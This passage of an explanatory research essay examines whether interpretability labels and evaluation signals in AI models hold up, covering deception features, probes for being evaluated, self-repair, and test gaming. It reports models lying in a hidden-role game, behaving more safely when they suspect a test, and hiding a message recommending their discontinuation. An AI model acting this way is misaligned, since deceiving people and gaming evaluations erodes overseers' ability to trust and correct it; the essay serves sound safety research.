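Some of these differences are sensible, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If a regulator wrongly removes a rare side effect from a drug's label, a few patients may not recognise a harm they could have stopped. If it wrongly keeps a frightening one, people may give up a drug that prevents heart attacks. IARC can leave a chemical unclassified with little harm, since other agencies regulate its use. A false alarm about a vaccine can bring back measles.

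All of these standards except the CDC's 2025 page accept a null result without proof that nobody was ever harmed. They also depend on the same kinds of evidence: large studies, a suitable range of exposure, enough time, and reasons to think that bias has not hidden an effect. None of the authorities sets a numerical margin in advance. IARC comes closest with its phrase "close to" 1, but reviewers must still decide whether 1.02, 1.05 or 1.13 qualifies.

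A regulator that applied the CDC's standard to statins could never remove a side effect from the leaflet, because a few extra cases among 62,000 people would always remain possible. IARC's standard is strict, but researchers can calculate how large a study would have to be to meet it.

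## Labels on the internal features of AI models

No agency reviews the labels on the internal features of AI models. Researchers choose some of these labels and use another AI model to generate many others. A wrong label could do harm, because a developer might rely on a "deception feature" to raise an alarm when a model lies, or switch the feature off to try to make the model honest.

### How activations get labels

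A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model updates a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Nobody assigns a meaning to these numbers in advance. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correlate with recognisable properties of the text.

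A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. They choose the property first and then look for a direction that separates examples with it from examples without it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe for "being evaluated" from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair matched in style and topic, but one indicated a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each layer, the researchers took the activations $a(x)$ at the last token of each prompt $x$ and averaged the differences:

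$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right].$$

The probe's score for a new prompt is $a(x)\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert$, which measures how far the prompt's activations lie along the direction $v$. A low score means that these activations resemble those for the evaluator prompts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and it is labelled only after the autoencoder has learned it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used an autoencoder with 131,072 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-27B model, which is too many to label by hand. Typically, a program collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model uses them to write a short description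 of the feature, such as "deception and betrayal".

The passages that activate a feature most strongly may be a poor guide to what it does on other text. If the feature is labeled "deception", those passages may also be about deception rather than examples of it, such as a news report on a fraud or a scene in which a character discovers an affair. A competent lie seldom mentions deception, and a statement like "I am a Liberal" reads the same whether or not it is true.

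### Three claims in one label

A label like "deception feature" can imply three different claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The feature responds to deception as a topic | Texts about deception and texts about other things |
| The feature shows that the model is deceiving someone | The model's lies and its honest answers in similar situations |
| The feature makes the model deceive | The model's answers with the feature turned up, turned down and left alone |

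Suppose a feature is active in 90 of 100 passages about fraud and betrayal and in 5 of 100 passages about other things. Suppose it is also active in 10 of 100 lies that a model tells and in 10 of 100 of its honest answers. The label "fraud and betrayal" describes the feature's topic well, but the feature is useless for detecting the model's lies. These figures don't show whether turning the feature down would make the model more honest.

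A feature can also be a good lie detector without making the model lie. Similarly, a fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but moving the needle by hand doesn't fill the tank. To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers use steering: they add or remove a direction in the activations and check whether the output changes. They can also ablate a component by setting its output to zero or replacing it with its output for an unrelated text.

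### "Deception" features during lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested features with deception labels in a game based on *Secret Hitler*, a board game about hidden identities. The prompt includes a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and casts the model as the secret leader of the Fascists. In round 6, two players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the model wins if the others elect it. All 38 models tested lied about their side at least once.

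Each model played 2 to 30 games, so the lying rates for individual models are rough. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 games. The prompt also included an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win". The game therefore shows that models will lie under that instruction, but it doesn't measure how often they would lie without it.

The researchers looked inside a model using Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Four features had labels that suggested they should be active during lies: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. An appendix describes two of the four as "consistently flagged". This may refer only to the keyword search that selected them,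 but it leaves some doubt about how inactive they were.

If the four features were inactive during most of the lies in this game, that counts against using them as lie detectors, regardless of how active they were during honest answers. But their labels may still describe their topics correctly. For example, "misinformation in news contexts" may be an accurate label for a feature that isn't active during lies in a party game.

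The secrecy feature should also be measured in honest players. The game is about hidden roles, so the feature might be just as active when an honest Liberal answers the same question. It would then be responding to the subject of the game, and an alarm based on it would go off for honest players too.

The researchers also tried steering a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a version of the game about snails and slugs. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, concealment and identity, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (fully active). Turning down the features with deception labels one at a time did not stop the model from lying. As a positive control, they turned down a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", which stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

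The control shows that the steering tool worked, but only on an easy test. Suppressing a topic removes words from the output, whereas making the model honest would change what it decides to do. A better control would be to steer a feature known to change a decision in the same game, such as whom the model votes for.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report three exceptions in an appendix:

- Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but made the output much less coherent.
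- Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that did not otherwise lead to lies.

The last exception is evidence that a feature with a deception label can cause lying, even though suppressing such features didn't prevent lying. The formal-declarations feature is also a warning, because nothing in its label suggests that it would affect honesty.

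The null results are also imprecise. If turning down a feature made the model honest in three games out of ten, three games in a row would still end in lies about 34% of the time. To exclude an honesty rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, a researcher would need 29 games that all ended in lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues say their trials were few and call their findings preliminary. They also acknowledge that some features that broke the model's ability to play may have mattered for lying.

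They suggest two explanations. The automatic labels may be wrong, or lying may depend on computations spread across the model that no single feature captures. If the labels are wrong, other features in the same autoencoder should separate lies from honest answers. If the autoencoder has missed the mechanism, its features should do much worse at this than the raw activations, even when a detector combines many of them.

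Their second experiment provides little evidence about deception because it compared compliance with refusal, not lies with honest answers. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the answers in which it made the trade with those in which it refused. When they plotted the features without using the labels, the two groups formed visibly different clusters, which seems to support the idea that the labels are wrong. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", and an answer that makes a trade naturally contains more trading language than a refusal does.

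### Combining many features

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran a more direct test in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicts information the model has been given. They selected 1,598 features from a published set of labelled features, choosing ones whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". They then trained one classifier on the highest, lowest and average activity of all these features over a reply.

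The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.903, while a classifier trained on the raw activations reached 0.993. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would catch about 31% of lies with an AUC of 0.903 and about 87% with an AUC of 0.993.

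The features with deception labels therefore contained a lot of information about lying when the classifier used them together. This doesn't contradict the finding that features were inactive in the game, because Cundy and Gleave used a different model, different features and a different kind of lie. A weak signal spread over hundreds of features could also be undetectable in any four of them.

The result doesn't show that the labels are right, either. Cundy and Gleave report no comparison with 1,598 randomly chosen features. If features about cooking or grammar had also reached 0.9, choosing features with "deceit" in their labels would have made no difference. The classifier may partly detect the form of a reply, such as whether it opens with "Yes" or "No", and many unrelated features could carry that information.

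Moustafa and colleagues compared raw activations with sparse features in the same layer of the same model, using 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset for training. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. These are the AUCs for their simplest probe:

| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
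| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong answers to questions about biological and cyber threats | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The values in the two columns are close, so the autoencoder doesn't seem to have lost much of the information that the probe could use. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the small differences were statistically significant. Neither probe worked well on new kinds of lie, which is the larger problem.

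An AUC of 0.35 is worse than guessing because the association is reversed, meaning that honest answers usually get higher "deception" scores than lies. A test that mixed these lies with false claims about being human could show almost no overall association, even though the probe's scores are associated with each kind of lie.

The activations still contained information about these lies. Moustafa and colleagues followed each answer with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and trained a new probe on half of each test set. On the other half, its AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 with raw activations and was almost the same with sparse features. This suggests the label "deception" is too broad. Different signals may go with different kinds of lie, and a probe trained on one kind may not detect another.

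### A direction for "being evaluated"

The features in the lying game mostly failed both as detectors and as controls. In Heidari and colleagues' study, a direction hardly predicted verbalised evaluation awareness, which is a model's statement in its written reasoning that it may be being tested. Steering along that direction nevertheless produced such statements.

The study used six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In each model's best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7. The two sets also differed in topic, style and length, which may account for some of the separation, although the 16 pairs used to build the probe had no such differences.

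The researchers then gave each model 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and collected three outputs per prompt. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, scored every output from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). If the probe's direction led models to mention testing, prompts with a stronger evaluation reading from the probe should have produced outputs with higher scores.

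The probe's correlations were weak, with the strongest in any layer of any model below 0.19. They were higher than those for random directions in only two models, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). In the detailed results, the baseline is the highest value from ten random directions, so a weak but real association could fall below it.

Range restriction makes this null result much less informative than it looks. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. If $q$ is the share of outputs with a score above 0, and almost all of those have the same score, the rank correlation is approximately

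$$\rho = 2(\text{AUC} - 0.5)\sqrt{3q(1-q)},$$

where the AUC measures how well the probe separates outputs that mention testing from those that don't. Even a perfect probe could reach only about 0.41 in Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of outputs scored above 0. In Nemotron3-49B, only five of the 3,000 outputs did, so the limit was about 0.07. No probe could have produced a correlation near 0.19 in that model.

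By the same formula, the correlation of 0.188 in Qwen3-32B corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74 and the random directions' 0.134 to about 0.67, so the probe's advantage was modest. All the prompts in this comparison also came from one benchmark, and a probe that distinguishes tests from ordinary use may have little to distinguish among 1,000 tests.

Heidari and colleagues ran the steering experiment on four of the models. They added the direction to the activations as each model generated text, at up to the average length of the activations. Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty outputs. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the scores, but they were already close to zero and could not fall much.

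Steering can therefore make some models talk about being tested, but this doesn't show that the direction normally causes such talk. A strong push along a direction built from the words "AI evaluator" might simply introduce the topic of evaluators, much as the banana feature affects talk of bananas. The main results also don't include steering at the same strength along random directions, which would show how much of the change any large disturbance could cause.

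A better test of the direction's ordinary role would start with outputs in which an unsteered model mentions testing. Researchers could then remove the direction and see whether those statements stop. They would need far more such outputs than these models produced, and would need to know whether other parts of the model had compensated for the removal.

### Self-repair

Removing a component from a model may have no visible effect even when the component matters, because other parts of the model can compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a named athlete played. They replaced one layer's output with its output for other prompts and measured the change in the score of the word the model would otherwise have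 chosen.

Later layers reduced the damage. One contributed more to the word's score than before, and others, which normally lower the leading word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warned against concluding from a small effect that a component is unimportant.

Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to smaller components, called attention heads, and to the general range of text that models train on. It found imperfect, noisy self-repair in several models.

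Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that other components take over when one is removed. They argue that some components were opposing it all along, and that removing it merely ended the opposition. Suppose one component adds 10 points to the right answer's score and a second responds by subtracting 4, for a net gain of 6. Removing the first also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 6. An observer who expected a fall of 10 might think that another component had supplied the other 4.

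To test this, they asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. Instead of just deleting that signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

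$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

"Own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is the slope of its response to the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the component is a counterweight. Of the 81 later components the researchers examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines predicted the results fairly well even at strengths left out of the fit, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only after a loss should have stayed flat and then jumped.

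This is good evidence for standing opposition in that task, but it covers only a one-word answer to a true-or-false question. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

On either explanation, a small effect after removing a component doesn't show that the component plays no role. Researchers can check for a backup by removing the component and its suspected backup together. In the lying game, suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lies when suppressing one did not. This is consistent with backups, but damage to the model might also explain it, since the model's output became less coherent.

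Self-repair is usually incomplete, so a precise null result can still count against a label. If a feature supposedly adds 10 points to a score, and other components can restore 70% of the loss, removing it should still lower the score by about 3 points. If a study rules out a fall that large, the label can be right only if the other components compensate much more than McGrath and colleagues found.

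*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a very small model with 82 million parameters. Each of ten cycles removed up to 50 features that seemed related to deception and then trained the model further on false statements. A "deception score" fell sharply after each removal and recovered during the training. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

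Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the model and hard to remove. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the model was trained again to produce falsehoods after every removal of features. Relearning a skill is different from self-repair, which happens immediately and without training. The study also did not compare these results with the effect of removing random features, as Kapelko acknowledges.

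The score itself is doubtful. It divides a feature's highest activity on false statements by its average activity on true ones. A feature that behaves identically on both sets would usually score well above 1, because the highest of many values exceeds their average. The score also measures the activity of features, not how often the model produces falsehoods. Removed features count as inactive, so some of the fall in the score after each removal came from the calculation itself.

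In a failed early attempt, Kapelko blocked the same features in every cycle, and perplexity rose to as much as 120 after one round of further training. He concluded that training had changed the model's internal representations so much that the old features were no longer valid. Heidari and colleagues found that the "being evaluated" direction changed between the original Olmo models and their first fine-tuned versions, but stayed almost the same through later training. A label that passed every test on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, so researchers need to test it again after further training.

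## Labels on what AI models write during evaluations

Text is easier to inspect than activations, so safety researchers also read what a model writes while they test it. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a safety test, this reasoning sometimes includes a sentence such as "the user might be testing me", an example of the verbalised evaluation awareness that Heidari and colleagues tried to predict. Researchers often treat such a sentence as a sign of test gaming, meaning that the model has detected the test, behaves well because of it, and would behave worse with a real user.

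This interpretation can be wrong. Answers that come with the sentence may be no safer than other answers, or may be safer for some other reason. The model may also respond to signs of a test without writing about them, so that deleting the sentence changes nothing and the safety score is still misleading.

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own chain of thought, so a sentence there about being tested can affect the answer. But a suspicious-looking request may cause both the sentence and a refusal. The sentence would then be correlated with the refusal without causing it, just as stained fingers are correlated with lung cancer because smoking causes both.

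### Adding and removing the sentence

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether the written words matter in eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each. One scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4, another presented scenarios in which misbehaving would help the model reach a goal, and the other two covered moral dilemmas and political opinions.

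They made three comparisons, always between answers to the same prompt:

- **Natural.** They ran each prompt ten times and compared the runs that mentioned testing with the runs that didn't.
- **Injection.** They inserted a sentence about being evaluated into a chain of thought that had none, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a sentence about the model's own thinking that had nothing to do with evaluation.
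- **Removal.** They cut a chain of thought just before its first mention of testing and had the model continue until it produced a version without one. As a control, they cut just after the mention instead.

They measured the effects with Cohen's $\omega$, whose standard formula is

$$\omega = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}},$$

where $q_i$ is the share of control answers in category $i$ and $p_i$ is the share when the mention of testing is present. If the control answers divide evenly between two options, an $\omega$ of 0.06 means a shift of 3 percentage points. These were the results when they pooled the models:

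| Comparison | Effect (ω) |
|---|---|
| Injection a third of the way through | At most 0.06 |
| Removal | At most 0.12 |
| Natural | At most 0.31, with shifts of up to 3.7 percentage points |
| Injection at the very start, political questions | 0.27, a shift of 11.3 percentage points |

Knecht and colleagues concluded that a written mention of testing does not imply test gaming. They suggested that models settle on an answer early and write about the test afterwards.

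The natural differences matter more than the figure of 3.7 points suggests. Cohen's convention treats an effect of 0.1 as small and 0.3 as medium. The formula gives extra weight to changes in rare answers because a change of a few points can be a large share of them. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, a fall of 3.7 points removes about three-quarters of them.

### Why the averages were small

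Knecht and colleagues gave several reasons for caution about their own result. Different models moved in different directions, so their shifts partly cancelled out in the pooled figures. On political questions, GPT-OSS-120B shifted towards left-leaning answers by 26.1 points, while other models that moved became noncommittal. On the safety benchmark, Qwen3-32B produced most of the effect, and every other model had an $\omega$ below 0.08. Cancellation explains some of the flat political average, but not the weak safety effects in the other seven models.

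The models also seldom misbehaved, because the researchers tested them as released, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). If 98% of answers are already safe, suspicion of a test can't raise that share by more than 2 percentage points. This is range restriction again, and it weakens the null result on the two benchmarks that matter most for test gaming.

On political questions, injecting the sentence at the start produced the 11.3-point shift in the table, but injecting it a third of the way through had almost no effect ($\omega$ = 0.01). This fits the idea that models commit to an answer early. But it also shows that the words can change an answer if they come early enough, so the study doesn't support the general claim that they have no effect.

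In the removal experiment, models often wrote another sentence about testing after the researchers cut the first one, and many were still doing so at the limit of 20 attempts. If the analysis left out those cases, it kept the ones in which suspicion was easiest to remove.

### Refusals in FORTRESS

Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in a study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), came to the different conclusion stated in their title, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, which reuses their method, about 3–6% of responses in their study mentioned a possible test, and refusals of harmful requests were 3–18 points more common among these responses.

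A comparison across different prompts can produce such a gap even if the words have no effect on refusals. Suppose a model refuses one request 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and mentions testing in 30% of its responses to the first and 2% to the second. With equal numbers of responses to each, 85% of the responses that mention testing are refusals, compared with 43% of the rest. *Tracing eval awareness* warns of this problem and compares responses to the same question instead. In that comparison, the gap in refusals varied a lot over the model's training.

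Aranguri and Bloom also had experimental evidence. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri reports that sentences about testing caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on FORTRESS, a benchmark of jailbreak-style harmful requests. Knecht and colleagues, who had also tested Kimi K2.5 but on different prompts, objected that this causal result came from one model on one benchmark.

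Both results could be right. A sentence about testing can change few answers to a request that the model almost always handles safely, but it may lead to a refusal when the model is already close to refusing. FORTRESS allows many more such changes, since Qwen3-32B, for example, refused about 45% of the time on a selection of its prompts. The Goodfire result is therefore evidence that the words can matter, though Knecht and colleagues' result counts against assuming that they matter everywhere.

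Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found another reason why an average might mislead. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 FORTRESS prompts, chosen because they often led the model to mention testing. Some statements about testing concerned capabilities ("the user is testing whether I can follow instructions"), and others concerned safety ("the user is testing my boundaries"). The model complied with the harmful request in 57% of responses with a capability statement and 25% of those with a safety statement, a gap of 32 points (interval 20 to 42).

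"Evaluation awareness" therefore covers both statements that a prompt tests capability and statements that it tests safety. In Zhuang and Aranguri's pooled data, the model refused 35% of the time when it didn't mention testing, 43% when it mentioned only capability testing, and 80% when it mentioned only safety testing. A benchmark that elicits mostly capability statements would show a much weaker association with refusal than one that elicits mostly safety statements. These percentages come from different mixes of prompts, so they don't show how much either kind of statement changes the answer.

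Zhuang and Aranguri then inserted sentences of each type into responses that had not mentioned testing. The choice of sentence changed compliance by 21.9 points in the pair they emphasise. But they report in their results section that safety sentences increased compliance, and in their discussion that these sentences increased refusal. The experiment is evidence that the wording affects compliance, but we can't tell from it which wording makes the model safer.

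They also cut the chain of thought just before a statement about testing and had Qwen3-32B continue from there. The model wrote another statement of the same type in 66% of the continuations. They concluded that the prompt and earlier reasoning had already made such a statement likely, so comparing continuations from before and after the original sentence could not isolate that sentence's effect.

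### Suspicion without words

A response that doesn't mention testing may still come from a model that has detected the test. Aranguri measured this by calculating the probability, at each sentence boundary, that a model would write "The user might be testing", whether or not it did. For Kimi K2.5, this probability was much the same in responses that mentioned testing and responses that didn't. On FORTRESS, whether a response mentioned testing explained only 0.4% of the variance in the response's highest probability, while whether the prompt had ever produced a mention explained 24.9%.

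Researchers who sort responses to one prompt by whether they mention testing may put almost equally suspicious responses into both groups. This looks like the misclassification in the French antibody study. Finding no difference in behaviour between the groups would then be weak evidence about the effect of suspicion, though it would still be evidence about the effect of writing the words. Aranguri's score doesn't measure suspicion directly either, because it measures how likely the model is to use a certain sentence.

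Steering experiments try to change a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes one from Anthropic's report on its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Researchers identified features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they steered against some of these features, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This is what we would expect if the test-gaming label were correct, but steering may also have directly affected the model's willingness to misbehave.

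Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate these effects in the model QwQ-32B. They looked for neurons (here, individual numbers inside a layer's computation) whose activity differed between sentences about testing and other sentences in the same chain of thought. They then fixed those neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. Across the models and benchmarks in their main experiments, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses mentioned testing before this intervention, and at most 1.4% did when it was applied to 5,000 neurons.

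In QwQ-32B, holding 30,000 of these neurons steady also lowered the refusal rate even on questions for which the model hadn't mentioned testing, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues divided the total fall in refusals into three parts. Losing the words accounted for 4–10%, though the intervals included zero. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to an activation direction that promotes refusal. The remaining 39–47% could be due to weaker unspoken awareness or to other internal changes.

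The words' small share of the effect depends partly on how often they appear. Suppose 10% of responses mention testing, and the words raise the refusal rate in those responses by 10 points. Removing the words would lower the overall rate by 1 point. If the whole intervention lowered it by 15 points, the words would account for about 7% of the fall, even though they clearly affect the responses that contain them.

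The direct contribution to refusal is also hard to interpret. It could be an unrelated function of the same neurons, in which case steering experiments exaggerate the effect of awareness. But if the neurons activate because the model has detected a test, and then push it towards refusing, this contribution is how awareness affects behaviour. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so the test-gaming label could still be correct. The experiment is, however, evidence against the idea that the model has to write about the test first.

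### Models with known test gaming

It would help to try these methods on models known to behave differently under test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used two models that researchers had trained to write more Python type hints (notes about what kind of data a program handles) in evaluations than in ordinary use. UK AISI's *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* explains that such models are useful because their extra type hints reveal awareness even when they write nothing about a test.

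Montoya and colleagues removed every mention of evaluation that they could detect from the models' reasoning. The models still used more type hints in evaluations, by 7.0 points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. So a model can adapt to tests without writing about them, and finding that removing the words has no effect can't refute the claim that the model adapts to tests. But the remaining gaps alone don't show how much the words had contributed. Training a model to have a harmless coding habit also may not reproduce how test gaming would arise on its own.

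*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found something similar in another specially trained model. Steering the model towards recognising an evaluation increased its test behaviour without a proportional increase in written awareness. Further experiments suggested that writing about the test reinforced the change, so the words may contribute to the change without being necessary for it. The paper also applied four steering methods from Anthropic's model reports to Kimi K2.5. Only one worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness, so the Sonnet 4.5 result may not apply to other models.

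### A finding that did not replicate

In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, a single-author draft report, Jonnalagadda (2026) put the cue in the model's instructions. The cue was a notice that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the model's answers and compare them with its behaviour in deployment. The notice raised the share of Qwen3-235B's responses that mentioned testing from 7% to 45% across a mixed set of tasks.

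To find out whether the words carried the effect on refusals, Jonnalagadda divided the safety prompts into two groups. In one group, the notice led the model to mention testing when it otherwise hadn't. In the other, the model didn't mention testing with or without the notice. If $\Delta$ is the change in refusals that the notice produced, the estimate is

$$\Delta_{\text{began mentioning}} - \Delta_{\text{never mentioned}}.$$

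The first estimate was 22.2 points (1.4 to 42.9), which seemed to show that the words mattered. Jonnalagadda then registered a plan to repeat the test on new prompts, with a rule for when to abandon the finding. The new estimate was −1.7 points (−17.5 to 13.9), so Jonnalagadda followed the rule and treated the first result as a false positive.

The repeat is a good reason to stop claiming that the words are responsible for the effect, but it doesn't show that the words have no effect, since its interval still includes an effect of almost 14 points. The difference between the two estimates has a p-value of about 0.07, so they don't clearly contradict each other. The model's own response to the notice also determined each prompt's group, so the grouping wasn't random.

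The more informative finding in the repeat was that the notice raised refusals from 47.8% to 69.6% even among prompts for which Qwen3-235B never mentioned testing, an increase of 21.7 points (interval 9.8 to 33.7). This rules out the claim that the notice works only through written mentions of testing, at least of the kind the study counted.

In Claude Opus 4.7, the notice had the opposite effect. Among safety prompts for which the model never mentioned testing, the refusal rate fell from 58.5% to 24.6%. Jonnalagadda suggests that the model may have read the mention of deployment as a cue to comply, but a later experiment that tested each part of the notice separately did not link the effect to any one part. On a broader set of prompts, the notice changed the average refusal rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points in any of six models, so those averages alone would not reveal the large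 effects on the safety prompts.

### "Consequence-driven" models

Another label, "consequence-driven", describes a model that misbehaves to bring about some outcome. Many arguments about humans losing control of AI systems assume that a model will resist humans when resistance would help it reach a goal. A consequence-driven model should break rules more often when breaking them would help it reach its goal.

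Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested this prediction as part of a larger study of 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, a model sorted messages for a chief executive and could hide one that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers randomly varied 12 factors, including whether the misbehaviour would achieve its purpose, and collected 628,653 samples. Their statistical model was

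$$\text{odds of misbehaviour} = \exp\big(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})\big),$$

where $b$ is a baseline and each $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of one factor. A factor that doubles the odds would raise a 5% rate of misbehaviour to about 9.5%.

Whether the action would work had only a small effect on misbehaviour, which Järviniemi and colleagues took as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences. The study did detect other influences in the same settings, such as giving the model a goal or creating a conflict between its goal and the humans' wishes. Of the clear effects these two factors had, 92% were increases in misbehaviour.

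These are useful positive controls, but they were easier for the models to notice. The researchers often described a conflict or threat over several paragraphs, but tended to give subtler information about whether an action would work. They also had no reliable way to check what the models believed. If a model thought that hiding the message would work in both versions, they couldn't tell from equal rates of misbehaviour whether its behaviour depended on expecting success.

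One of the study's results suggests that some models noticed the difference. In the Claude 4.5 models, whether the action would work had about as much effect on how often they wrote about being tested as conflicts and threats did. Two effects may therefore have offset each other. A version in which misbehaviour would succeed might tempt the model to act but also make it suspect a test, which could stop it from acting. The study didn't test this explanation, but it is worth checking before treating the small effect as a refutation.

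The researchers also had to change their settings until some misbehaviour appeared, because the first versions typically produced none. This can create false associations. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they had selected a version that produced an unusual amount of it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by judging each change on random combinations of the factors. They concede that the results may still not apply to more natural situations.

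The null result is therefore modest evidence against a strong, general tendency to misbehave for the sake of results. It doesn't show that models ignore consequences when those consequences are obvious. A better test would state plainly whether the action can succeed, then ask in a separate run whether the model understands this, so that the question doesn't influence its behaviour.

### Self-reported personality

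Researchers also give models personality questionnaires and label them "agreeable" or "cautious" based on their scores. These are semantic labels, and anyone who uses them to choose a model expects the scores to predict its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks that measured qualities such as risk-taking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The answers did not reliably predict the behaviour.

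How much this counts against the labels depends on how strong an association they imply. In people, a trait score usually correlates only about 0.2 or 0.3 with behaviour in any one situation. If a comparison of 20 models found a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.44 to 0.44, so it couldn't rule out a correlation as strong as the one in people. Ruling out 0.3 would take about 44 models, or more if many came from the same developers and behaved alike.

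Han and colleagues' experiments with personas avoid much of this problem. When they instructed a model to adopt a personality, its questionnaire answers changed as intended, but the behaviour those answers were supposed to predict changed little or inconsistently. The tasks may have been poor measures of the traits. But by Cronbach and Meehl's rule, a developer shouldn't rely on a questionnaire to predict how a model will act until someone has shown that it can.

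### How far the comparison with epidemiology goes

Researchers can rerun a model from exactly the same point with one sentence added or removed, as many times as they like, which epidemiologists can't do with a patient. The model keeps no memory of the previous run unless researchers supply one. Because answers usually involve random sampling, they compare probabilities rather than single outcomes, but they still get much closer than epidemiologists to seeing the same individual with and without an exposure. They can also randomise more factors at once than drug trials, which seldom test more than two or three. Järviniemi and colleagues randomised 12.

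Cheap reruns can make a study look more precise than it is. If the effect varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and individual runs add noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the standard error of the average effect over $m$ prompts with $k$ runs each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}{m}}.$$

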